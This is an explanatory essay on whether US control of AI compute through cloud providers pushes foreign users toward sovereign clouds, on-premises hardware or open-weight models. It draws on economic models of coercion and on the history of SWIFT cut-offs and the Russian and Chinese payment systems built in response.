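# Does controlling AI through cloud providers drive users beyond that control?

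## Control of AI through cloud providers and the objection to it

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily, and three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, receive well over half of the spending on it. The United States government might therefore be able to control AI, at home and abroad, by ordering these companies to report who rents large amounts of computing, attach terms to the rental, or turn certain customers away. Critics object that using this power weakens it, because foreign governments and firms that see it used will stop relying on American clouds.

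### How AI runs on rented chips

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A developer trains the model by running vast amounts of text, images or other data through specialised chips to find values for these numbers that make it perform well. Once the model is in use, each question from a user requires further computation, called inference, on the same sort of chip. Training and inference both require processing power, known as compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that training is the most compute-intensive part of development. But many copies of a finished model can run at once, so inference also takes a lot of compute.

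The data centres behind the most capable models hold tens of thousands of these chips. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), AI developers often rent because few want to pay for all that hardware in advance and large operators can run it more cheaply. They mostly rent infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which provides raw computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. According to *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), the customer specifies a job, and the cloud company finds machines for it, deals with breakdowns and charges according to use. The customer can change how much capacity it uses from week to week.

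The supply chain starts with the chip maker. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The data centre's owner provides the building, electricity and cooling, and a cloud company rents out the chips inside. A model company trains and runs its models on those chips, and the user reaches a model through an app or the cloud company's own catalogue.

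One company often fills several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out capacity and trains models. In other cases a different company fills each role. Brackett mentions that Oracle hired a firm named Crusoe to build capacity for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent most of their compute from partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from a competitor, xAI. A rule that applied only to rented compute would miss companies that train models in their own data centres, so Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover compute that a company supplies to itself.

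### How concentrated the market is

Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses figures from Synergy Research Group, puts Amazon's share at 26%, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. Alibaba, the largest provider outside the United States, had 4%. The three leaders, usually called hyperscalers, together held 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. Amazon lost three percentage points over the year, but Google gained three, and the newcomers that Haranas singles out (CoreWeave, SpaceX and Anthropic) are also American.

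These shares cover every use of the cloud. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, the three hyperscalers plus Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs records, of where AI compute is located, regardless of who owns it. Of the compute added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. A Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. If foreign users were already leaving American infrastructure in large numbers, one might expect that share to fall. This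 is weak evidence, though, since American demand may have grown faster than demand elsewhere.

The national shares also show little about who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of where the largest machines are located, warns that customers can use many of them from abroad through cloud services.

The national shares are also a poor guide to who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that customers can reach many of the largest machines from abroad through cloud services. This remote access lets them use chips without owning or importing them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

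### Why regulators look to compute

The argument for governing AI through compute took its usual form in the paper by Sastry and colleagues. They compare compute with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy and pass on at almost no cost. Compute has four properties that make it easier to govern:

- It is detectable. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power.
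- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it.
- It is quantifiable. Engineers can measure how much computing power a customer has, and report and verify the figure.
- Few firms make it. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the machines that fabrication requires.

Heim and colleagues apply the argument about chips to the companies that rent them out. Banks already keep records on their customers and block illicit payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding. A cloud company could do similar work for AI because it has billing data and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. It could probably use these data to tell whether a job is training or inference and how much compute the job has used. It would need access to a customer's code and data to tell what data the customer is training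 on.

Renting also gives a government more lasting control than selling does, because a seller has little control over a chip after delivery, whereas a cloud company can close an account at any time. A cloud chokepoint exists where a few cloud companies, answerable to one government, can grant, monitor or refuse access to the computing that AI needs. The government that can order them to do so is the controlling state.

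Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous models need little compute, that better algorithms reduce the amount a given ability requires, and that controls create incentives for "diversion, evasion, circumvention, and decoupling". Decoupling is close to the objection that critics raise against cloud controls.

### Seeing, setting conditions and refusing

A controlling state can use the chokepoint in three ways. First, it can have cloud companies record who rents compute and how much, and pass on some of that information. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a company to establish who a customer is and who owns it before serving it, is one example. Second, the state can set conditions, such as requiring customers to hold a license or report their largest training runs. Third, it can have the companies refuse a customer altogether. Heim and colleagues make a similar distinction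 between record keeping, verification and enforcement.

Customers need not react the same way to monitoring, conditions on use, and refusal of service. A hospital that dislikes being monitored may be satisfied with encryption, or with a contract that limits what the provider records, and may never look for another supplier. Most customers will accept conditions that are easy to meet. A customer who is refused service has nothing to negotiate over, and the refusal may also alarm customers who have never had trouble themselves.

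In practice, however, the three are hard to separate. A government must know who customers are before it can refuse particular ones, so a foreign ministry may reasonably treat a reporting rule as preparation for a cut-off, whatever the controlling state intends.

### The objection as a chain

The objection has four steps. First, a state uses its power over cloud companies to control AI. Second, foreign users and their governments come to fear their dependence on those companies. Third, they invest in alternatives. Fourth, once the alternatives are in place, the state can no longer monitor the users it is concerned about, impose rules on them or deny them service. The result is decentralization, meaning that compute and models move to suppliers the state cannot direct.

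Heim and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They warn that AI work may move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments adopt the same rules, and that oversight may hurt American providers' sales abroad, including to foreign public bodies. Economists have also modelled the trade-off between using such power and keeping it.

Each step in this argument can fail. Dependence on a provider can cause fear even if the provider's power is never used. That fear may lead to speeches but no investment. Moving is also difficult. Ramzanali (2025) notes in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that large datasets take a long time to transfer, that cloud companies charge fees for taking data out, and that their programming tools differ. Finally, an alternative may serve thousands of ordinary customers without helping the few whom the control was meant to stop.

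### Three exits and what they still depend on

Users who want to avoid control through cloud providers have three main options. The first is a sovereign cloud, a service designed to limit foreign legal or operational control, though how far it does so varies by design. Even a cloud that is locally owned, locally staffed and governed by local law needs AI chips, most of which are designed in the US and made in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

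On-premises compute means machines that the user owns or hosts instead of renting from a cloud company, so no cloud company can close the user's account or report on them. But the user has to pay up front, secure power and skilled staff, and can no longer add capacity for a month and then drop it. They also have to go back to the chip makers for every new generation of hardware.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. It frees the user from the model company, which cannot recall copies once it has published the weights. But the user still needs hardware, and someone who runs the model on rented Amazon machines is still an Amazon customer. An open-weight model therefore puts a user beyond the control of cloud providers like Amazon only if it runs on a sovereign cloud or on-premises hardware. The user also relies on some developer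 to keep training and publishing new models.

All three exits therefore tend to move dependence from the cloud company back to the chip maker. The United States has controls there too, so a country that leaves American clouds can still be subject to them.

### Three tests

Evidence that somebody built an alternative does not by itself support the objection. Three further questions matter in any given case:

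1. Did the control cause the substitution? Governments also build clouds for privacy, for industrial policy or because prices are high. What counts is the investment that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the control.
2. Did the substitute become good enough? This depends on the job. A cloud that suits a tax office may be useless for training a leading model, and the standard keeps rising: Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.
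3. Did the control then fail at its purpose? A reporting rule fails if the customers it was meant to reveal have moved out of view. A refusal meant to delay a weapons program by two years has succeeded if the program loses two years, even if a substitute arrives in the third.

The answers can differ, as they do in this example of an invented country, Varnia. In 2024 its parliament funds a national cloud, to keep health and tax records under Varnian privacy law and to bring jobs to a former steel town. In 2026 the United States orders American cloud companies to refuse one Varnian customer, a military laboratory that wants to train a model for missile design. The national cloud opens six months later with 3,000 Nvidia chips, and the minister at the ceremony mentions the American order. Newspapers report that Varnia built its own cloud in response to the cut-off.

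Parliament approved the money two years before the order, so the order was not the reason the cloud was built. The cloud handles tax records well, but the laboratory would need ten times as many chips and still has no model, so the control has worked so far. If parliament had doubled the budget in response to the order, the American government would have been responsible for half of the cloud, and it would still matter whether the extra chips brought the laboratory any closer to its model.

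## An economic model of coercion and substitution

The objection to cloud controls is one case of a more general argument that when a state exploits other countries' dependence on it, it gives them a reason to end that dependence. Political scientists have described where this power comes from, and economists have built a mathematical model of when a state loses it by using it.

### Hubs that let a state watch or exclude

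Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that the networks of finance and the internet have become concentrated around a few hubs, most of them in the United States and other rich countries. Many liberal scholars had expected globalization to spread economic ties widely, so that countries would depend on one another and none could easily coerce the rest. Hubs form as new users join a network, since they tend to choose the node, such as a bank or computer, that already has the most users. They do so partly because many services become more useful as more people join. A rival then needs both a better service and a large group of users willing to move together.

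Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In the cloud, a know-your-customer rule relies on the panopticon effect, and an order to refuse a customer relies on the chokepoint effect.

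A state with authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions that can compel the hub to act. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies could both monitor financial messaging and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States could make hub companies hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that they cut off other states. The same distinction matters for every cloud rule, because a law that lets the government demand a provider's records may not let it order the provider to refuse service to a customer.

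Farrell and Newman's argument does not cover commodity markets with many suppliers and no network infrastructure. Rented computing falls somewhere between those markets and payment networks. A payment system is worthless to a bank whose partners have not joined, but an hour on a chip does not become more useful because other people rent the same chip. Larger cloud companies are cheaper, and their software and stored data tie customers to them, but a customer can leave without persuading others to leave too. That should make a cloud somewhat easier to replace than a payment network.

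Farrell and Newman's later writing is about what dependent countries do once they feel threatened. In *The Enshittification of American Power*, a 2025 essay for the magazine *Wired*, they describe how the Canadian province of Ontario cancelled a contract with Starlink, an American satellite internet service, leaving Canada to pay much more for physical connections or wait for satellites of its own. They say other governments might follow by finding alternative cloud platforms for vital work. Farrell's blog post on the essay, *The enshittification of American hegemony*, compares the Trump administration to online platforms that treat their users badly, betting that those users have nowhere else to go.

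More recently, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) discusses the chip supply chain and warns that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use chokepoints. *The Chokepoint Trap* (Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan, 2026) goes further, with a subtitle predicting that the search for economic security will end in "geopolitical calamity". Both warn about where the use of chokepoints is leading, but neither estimates how much power a government would lose by using a given control.

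### A threat and its limit

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a world in which one state can coerce the others. They call it the hegemon, and it plays the part of the controlling state. Their main example is payment systems, though they expect the reasoning to hold in other sectors with economies of scale. Firms in each foreign country can combine a global service, which the controlling state supplies, with a home alternative. Events then unfold in a fixed order:

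1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies or limits on its own firms' use of the two services. It cannot change them later.
2. The controlling state makes each foreign firm an offer. The firm can pay and change how much of each service it uses, or it can lose access to the global service.
3. Each firm accepts or refuses, and production takes place.

A firm accepts only if complying costs it less than losing access, or at most the same. Let V be its profit with access, T the payment that the controlling state demands, and V₀ its profit without access. The firm accepts if

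V − T ≥ V₀.

The controlling state can therefore demand at most V − V₀, and this gap is its power over the firm. The payment can stand for any concession that the firm would rather not make, including a political one.

Suppose a software company in Varnia earns 100 a year on American clouds and would earn 60 on the Varnian national cloud. The American government could then demand concessions worth up to 40. If Varnia improves its national cloud until the company would earn 80 there, the limit falls to 20, even if the company never moves.

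In a comment published with the paper's 2024 version, the economist Javier Bianchi connects this to Thomas Schelling's older insight that countries should invest in their outside options to bargain better. So a half-empty national cloud may still improve a country's bargaining position.

### Why the benefit and the dependence grow together

In the model, economies of scale widen the gap between V and V₀. The global service becomes more productive as firms around the world use more of it, which raises V. The home service improves only with use at home, so it gets worse when Varnian firms move to the global service, and V₀ falls. Moving makes the firms richer, but the wider gap also makes them easier to threaten.

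A large cloud provider similarly spreads the cost of engineers, software and chip orders over many customers, so it can offer more for the same price. When it wins a customer from a local provider, the local provider has fewer customers to share its own costs.

Clayton and colleagues compare the controlling state with an imagined planner who cares equally about every country. The planner would subsidise each service by ξ/(1 + ξ) of its price, where ξ is the strength of the service's scale economies, because each user ignores the benefit to the others. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is 20%. The controlling state also values this benefit when firms use its own service, because more profitable customers can pay more. But it subsidises the home alternative less than the planner would, or even taxes it, because a weak alternative leaves customers with a worse V₀. The world therefore relies on the global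 service more than is efficient.

### Why every country leaves

Like other foreign governments, Varnia's sets its policy knowing that the controlling state will later take everything above V₀. Varnia's firms will end up with V₀ whether or not they use the global service, so using it brings Varnia no lasting gain. It also draws customers away from the home service, which lowers V₀. In the basic model, Varnia's best policy is therefore to ban the global service.

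Every other government reasons the same way, so all of them decouple fully and the controlling state ends up with no power. Every country would have been better off if no state had been able to coerce and no government had needed to defend itself. In 2024, Clayton and colleagues described a "fragmentation doom loop" in which each country's departure makes the global service less useful to the countries that remain, which gives them more reason to leave.

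The economists acknowledge that full decoupling is an extreme result. It depends on the controlling state being able to take the entire gain. Their more general model, with many industries and changing prices, produces only a tendency to move away from what the controlling state supplies.

In the basic model, a government subsidises its home cloud at the same rate, ξ/(1 + ξ), whether or not another state can coerce it, because the scale economies at home justify the subsidy anyway. The threat of coercion leads it to add the barrier against the foreign service. The model therefore suggests that spending on a national cloud is weak evidence that American controls caused the substitution. A rule that keeps public data off American clouds is better evidence, although privacy concerns could also explain it. The distinction is less sharp in the general model, where the threat can also lead governments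 to support home industries.

### What a binding promise can change

The controlling state can avoid this outcome by committing in advance to take only a fixed fraction μ of V. The firm then keeps (1 − μ)V, so Varnia gains whenever V rises and has a reason to let its firms use the global service.

In the earlier example, suppose the national cloud would improve if every Varnian customer used it, so that the software company would earn 70 on it. If the American government can take everything above V₀, Varnia bans American clouds, the company earns 70 and the American government gets nothing. If it can bind itself to taking 10% of V, Varnia stays, the company keeps 90 and the American government gets 10. Clayton and colleagues prove that, when there are many countries, a small enough μ leaves both the controlling state and the others better off than under full decoupling. They suggest that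 institutions such as the World Trade Organization can work this way, restricting a powerful state while keeping others in its network.

The promise has to be binding, because foreign governments choose their policies before they know what the controlling state will demand. A record of restraint may reassure them, but they cannot enforce it. Clayton and colleagues argue that the United States under President Trump and China under President Xi have used economic threats on a much larger scale than their predecessors, and that many countries are expanding their economic security policies as a result.

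A law that allowed refusals of cloud service only for a few named purposes, subject to court review, would probably come closer to a binding promise than an official's assurance. It would only have to convince ordinary customers that the government could not use their dependence as leverage in, say, a tariff dispute. It would not need to protect a military laboratory that wants to design missiles.

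### How much leverage a small alternative removes

The model also shows how power depends on market share. Treat everything of one kind that a country buys from abroad as a single basket, and let w be the share of that basket's cost that goes to supplies the controlling state can withhold. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign country's supply with another's. If s is 6, a 1% rise in one country's relative price reduces the relative quantity that buyers take from it by about 6%. If the controlling state withholds its supply, the price index of the foreign basket is multiplied by

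(1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1)).

Clayton and colleagues use an s of 6 for goods and non-financial services together. For finance they use 1.78, a weighted average of estimates for financial services and insurance. The formula then gives these multipliers:

| Share withheld (w) | Price multiplier at s = 6 | Price multiplier at s = 1.78 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 19 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
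| 80% | 1.38 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |

A fall in w from 95% to 85% triples what remains after a cut-off, from 5% of the basket to 15%. At s = 6, this reduces the price increase from 82% to 46%. At s = 1.78, it reduces the price multiplier from about 47 to about 11. A fall in w from 60% to 50% has a much smaller effect.

No such elasticity is known for AI compute, so these figures only illustrate the shape of the relationship. The elasticity probably also differs between computing jobs. A company that needs a standard Nvidia chip for a few hours can rent one from many providers. A company that has built its systems around Amazon's software, or needs ten thousand connected chips in one place, has far fewer options.

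The multiplier applies only to foreign supply, so home supply reduces the damage. Suppose Varnia gets half of its computing from home providers. Clayton and colleagues assume that home supply replaces foreign supply half as easily as one foreign supply replaces another, which would mean an elasticity of 3 when s is 6. Losing 95% of the foreign basket would then raise the overall price of Varnia's computing by about 24%, compared with 82% if all of its supply were foreign. The total damage also depends on the share of its budget that Varnia spends on computing.

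A country that depends almost entirely on one state's providers can remove much of that state's leverage by diversifying a little. According to Clayton and colleagues, an alternative provider with 10% of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion. Because the controlling state would lose the most leverage with the first few points of market share, it has good reason to use its power sparingly while it still controls nearly the whole market.

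A steady world market share can therefore be misleading. The three hyperscalers' 61% of cloud spending includes customers everywhere, even in the United States, and a particular ministry may depend on them for almost everything or almost nothing. The share that the controlling state can withhold also depends on its allies. In finance, Clayton and colleagues estimate that a coalition of the United States, the euro area, Japan, Taiwan and others controls more than 80 or 90% of the services many countries buy from abroad, much more than the United States controls alone. If a customer moves from an American to a French cloud, the United States can no longer cut it off alone, but a coalition that includes France might still be able to.

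### Where AI compute departs from the model

In the model, every government foresees coercion and prepares for it, but real governments have often overlooked their dependence. Farrell and colleagues write in their 2026 essay that policymakers used to ignore chokepoints. This strengthens the objection to cloud controls in one respect, because the first cut-off may alarm governments that had never considered the danger. Once they expect coercion, further cut-offs will add less to their fear. That fear may also have other causes. Duffy, in *America's Digital Empire Has a Trust Problem*, argues that the Trump administration's foreign policy is accelerating efforts to depend less on American hyperscalers. If that is right, cloud controls are only partly responsible for the substitution.

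The model also cannot show whether a substitute would arrive before a control had achieved its aim. It has one round, in which governments prepare and the controlling state then makes its threat. After a cut-off, firms can choose freely among existing suppliers, but a country cannot build a new financial system. Clayton and colleagues describe this as a medium-run view and leave "time to build" to future research.

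Limits on capacity can change the result in either direction. In the formula, the target is too small for its purchases to affect prices, so the remaining suppliers can serve it without charging more. But a small cloud company whose chips are already fully rented could not take on a whole country's customers, so the table would understate the damage from cutting that country off. If the controlling state instead wants to stop a single laboratory, a provider with a tiny share of the world market might have more than enough chips to serve it.

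The formula also overstates what Varnia gains if it reduces the American share of its rented computing from 95% to 85% by using a local company that buys Nvidia hardware. If the American government stops chip sales as well, the local company can only keep running the chips it has. How much time this gains Varnia depends on how quickly its computing needs grow.

Finally, the controlling state in the model wants firms to accept its offer, so it sets demands they will accept and no cut-off takes place. This fits a rule that lets customers keep their access if they report large training runs. It fits an outright refusal less well, because a laboratory that the state wants to keep away from AI chips cannot regain access by meeting demands. The formula can still help estimate how much the target loses from such a refusal, but the argument about how much the state should demand no longer applies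 directly.

### Pressure on firms and pressure on governments

In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask whether a controlling state should threaten foreign firms or their government. It can often pursue the same goal either way. To keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, for example, the United States could press ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, or press the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports.

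The model has a small country with two industries. One depends entirely on the controlling state's product. The other can also use a rival product, which improves as more firms in the country adopt it. The controlling state wants firms to give up the rival product.

Suppose Varnia's AI developers together earn 35 from work on American clouds. They earn another 50 from work on the national cloud if all of them use it, but this work would bring in only 30 if most had left and the service had deteriorated. The American government tells each developer separately to abandon the national cloud or lose access to American ones. Once the others have left, a developer complies because its share of the 35 from American clouds is larger than its share of the 30 from the national one. No developer takes into account that its own departure makes the national cloud worse for the rest.

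The Varnian government would take this into account. It knows that if it refuses on behalf of all the developers, they can stay on the national cloud together and earn 50. But the American government can now threaten the whole economy, including Varnian banks that run entirely on American clouds. If the banks earn 10 from that access, giving in preserves only 45, so the Varnian government refuses to abandon the national cloud completely. If the banks earn 25, giving in preserves 60, so it complies.

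Clayton and colleagues find that the controlling state has more reason to threaten firms when the rival product has stronger economies of scale, because it can then gain more by playing firms off against each other. It has more reason to threaten the government when it cares more about stopping the rival product, or when it has a lot of leverage over industries other than the one it wants to change.

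Individual companies may accept American conditions because each considers only its own costs, while their governments worry about the whole country's dependence. Signs of substitution might therefore appear first in public budgets and procurement rules, and only later, if at all, in the hyperscalers' sales.

When firms are the target in this model, their government does nothing in advance to protect them. The economists assume this to isolate the choice of target, and acknowledge that it excludes the defensive policies that their other paper focuses on. A controlling state that found firms easy to coerce could still provoke their government into building alternatives for the next dispute.

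They also suggest applying the comparison to groups of countries, with European states in place of the firms and the European Union in place of the government. If the state controlling cloud access negotiated with each European country separately, it could exploit each country's failure to consider how accepting its terms weakens a shared European cloud. The Union would consider this effect if it bargained for all of them, but the controlling state could then threaten every European industry at once.

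## SWIFT cut-offs and the payment systems built in response

Clayton and colleagues built their model around payments, where there is also a long record of how countries respond after others use a shared network against them. Iranian banks first lost access to SWIFT, the main network for messages between banks, in 2012. Russian banks began to lose access in 2022, eight years after their government started preparing for a cut-off.

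### What SWIFT carries and whose orders it follows

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks, but it does not move money. Suppose a Varnian importer owes a Turkish supplier a million dollars. The importer's bank sends another bank a SWIFT message with instructions on whom to credit. The money then moves through accounts that the banks hold with each other, and because the payment is in dollars, it normally passes through a bank in the United States. A bank cut off from SWIFT keeps its accounts and can still send instructions by other means, but these are slower and its partners have to check them by hand.

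Banks set up SWIFT in 1973 to replace the telex. According to its own account of sanctions, SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member institutions and has no authority to decide on sanctions. But it must obey European Union (EU) regulations, which can forbid it to serve a particular bank.

The United States cannot issue such a regulation, but it can threaten secondary sanctions, which penalize a foreign company for dealing with a target of American sanctions even if the company's own country allows the deal. The usual threat is to cut the company off from American banks, and so from the dollar. The threat is serious for SWIFT too, because its members need dollars.

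### The cut-offs of Iranian and Russian banks

In March 2012 an EU regulation prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, and SWIFT (2012) announced that it would disconnect them. After Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, the EU took many of the banks off its list in January 2016, and SWIFT reconnected them.

SWIFT's legal base in Europe did not protect Iranian banks from American pressure in 2018. The United States left the nuclear agreement that year and restored its own sanctions, while the EU stayed in. In November the US Treasury warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions if it kept serving the Iranian banks on the American list. SWIFT suspended some of them, although no EU regulation required it to. It called the step "regrettable" and cited only the stability of the global financial system as its reason.

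After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Parliament called on EU governments to consider excluding it from SWIFT. The governments decided against it, but Russia's central bank began building a replacement that year, long before Russian banks lost access.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, EU sanctions led SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian institutions and their Russian subsidiaries on 12 March 2022, and others in June (SWIFT, 2022). The EU at first spared two of the largest banks, Sberbank and Gazprombank, because they handled payments for Europe's oil and gas purchases, according to *Russian Banks Banned from SWIFT*, a notice from the insurer Shipowners' Club. SWIFT disconnected more banks in March and July 2025. By then the EU had gone beyond restricting payment messages and barred European companies from any transaction with certain Russian banks.

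### Russia's cards and its message system

Russia had the most success replacing card networks. In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the cards of a few Russian banks under American sanctions. Later that year, the central bank founded a national card company, which launched the Mir card and also processes domestic payments, according to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System*. The first Mir cards appeared in December 2015, and Russian law then required public-sector wages and many pensions to be paid onto them.

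Mir had 25.7% of the Russian card market at the end of 2021, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026). Visa and Mastercard still dominated when they announced in March 2022 that they would leave. Cards with their logos kept working in Russian shops because the national company was already processing the payments, but by May 2026 they had fallen below 17% of the market. Cashless payments made up 88.9% of Russian retail turnover in early 2026, so the withdrawal did not push shoppers back to cash.

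Mir, Russia's payment card system, did much worse abroad than at home. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that new agreements with Mir's operator could expose them to sanctions. Several Turkish banks stopped accepting the card within days. The technology still worked, but the banks had more to lose from being cut off from dollar business than they could earn from Russian tourists.

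Russia's substitute for SWIFT, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS), dates from 2014. It lets Russian banks keep exchanging instructions with each other even if SWIFT disconnects them. In January 2024 it had 159 foreign members from 20 countries, the central bank's governor told reporters, according to the Russian site www1.ru (2024). More than 11,500 institutions were connected to SWIFT that year, according to SWIFT's letter to shareholders. Interfax (2025) reports that the Russian central bank hid the list of SPFS members in April 2022, after a new wave of sanctions. Apparently, a foreign bank may prefer not to advertise its membership.

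### China's system and its use of SWIFT

China launched its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015 to make it easier to pay internationally in yuan. CIPS carries payment messages and also settles the payments. Direct members hold an account in the system, while indirect members have to go through a direct member. CIPS began with 19 direct and 176 indirect members, according to China Daily. By the end of August 2026 it had 1,853 members, 211 of them direct, according to *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 经济日报.

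CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan, or about $27.4 trillion, in the first ten months of 2026, according to a Bloomberg calculation in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That was more than in all of 2025. But it handled only about 36,000 payments a day in March 2026, according to the data company FXC Intelligence (2026). SWIFT carried an average of 53.3 million messages a day in 2024 and more than 68 million on its busiest day of 2025, according to its *A year of shared progress* (2025).

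This comparison makes SWIFT look larger than it is, because one payment can require several messages and many messages do not concern payments. A fairer comparison is with CHIPS, a private American system that settles dollar payments. CHIPS settles about $1.8 trillion a day, according to *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves* (Goldberg and Hannaoui, 2026). CIPS averaged $133.5 billion a day in March 2026, then a record, which is roughly 7% of the CHIPS figure.

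CIPS also relied on SWIFT, the network it might one day replace. In 2022 about 80% of its payments came with a SWIFT message, according to Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*. Only direct members can use CIPS's own messages instead, and their number has grown from 139 to 193 since 2024. Steil infers that many payment instructions have moved from SWIFT to CIPS. This would explain why the yuan's share of payments on SWIFT has fallen from a peak of 4.7% in July 2024 to under 3% in June 2026, while payments through CIPS have reached new records. The inference is plausible, but the number of members is not a measure of how many messages have moved, and FXC Intelligence still says a large proportion of CIPS payments depend on SWIFT.

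If Steil is right, the United States and Europe may lose the ability to track yuan payments well before they lose the power to block payments in dollars or euros. China's central bank governor puts the yuan's share of global payments at 3 to 4% on SWIFT data alone, and at 6 to 7% when CIPS and banks' internal transfers are included (Ding, 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*).

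Sanctions explain only some of this growth. According to Goldman Sachs figures cited by 凤凰网, bond investment makes up 46% of cross-border yuan transactions, and the yuan's share in settling China's goods trade rose from 13% in 2019 to 30%. China would have wanted a yuan payment system even without SWIFT cut-offs. But FXC Intelligence links the March 2026 surge to the American attacks on Iran, after which demand for yuan to settle oil sales reportedly rose in the Middle East.

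### Europe's company for trade with Iran, and its cards

After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted to preserve some trade with the country. In 2019 they founded INSTEX, a company that would match payments so that no money had to cross the border. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter who had sold something to Iran, and INSTEX's Iranian counterpart would match payments the same way in Iran.

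INSTEX completed one transaction in four years, a sale of about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medication in March 2020, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. Its shareholders, by then ten European countries, voted to dissolve it in March 2023 and blamed Iran. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) says that demand from European exporters was steady and that Iran blocked every later proposal for political reasons.

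That is the owners' own explanation for the failure, and American pressure probably contributed. European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when the Trump administration cancelled a set of sanctions waivers. INSTEX relied on importers' money to pay exporters, so it could do little when there were hardly any imports. It also concentrated on humanitarian goods, which American sanctions already exempted, so it never gave European companies a way to continue the trade that the United States most wanted to stop.

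Europe is trying to reduce its reliance on Visa and Mastercard, which handle most card payments in the euro area, even though nobody has cut off its access to them. In 2024, a group of European banks launched Wero, which moves money directly between bank accounts. The European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro, and in October 2025 it said it aimed to be ready to issue one in 2029 if lawmakers passed the necessary legislation in 2026. Both projects also have commercial motives, and neither has come close to displacing the American networks. Still, they suggest that a government may pay for a substitute because it has seen other countries lose access.

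### How far trade moved away from the dollar

The largest measured shift is in the currencies used to invoice Russia's imports. In *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025) studied customs records of individual transactions from 2016 to 2023, which show the currency of each invoice. They found that the yuan became more common even where neither the buyer nor the seller used it at home, a role that economists call a vehicle currency.

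| Russian imports | Second half of 2021 | Second half of 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yuan share of all imports, by value | 3.7% | 36.3% |
| Yuan share of imports from China | 28% | 82% |
| Yuan share of imports from third countries | 0.6% | 12% |
| Importers using the yuan as a vehicle currency | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| Importers using the dollar as a vehicle currency | 54% | 32.8% |

Some of this happened because Russia bought more from China and less from the West. To separate the causes, Chupilkin and colleagues compared how much different groups of transactions changed after the sanctions began. Compared with imports from countries that had imposed sanctions, the yuan's share rose about 24 percentage points more in imports from China and about 4 points more in imports from other neutral countries. Use of the yuan as a vehicle currency rose by an extra 4.5 points where the seller's central bank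 had an active currency swap agreement with China's, which makes yuan easier to spend.

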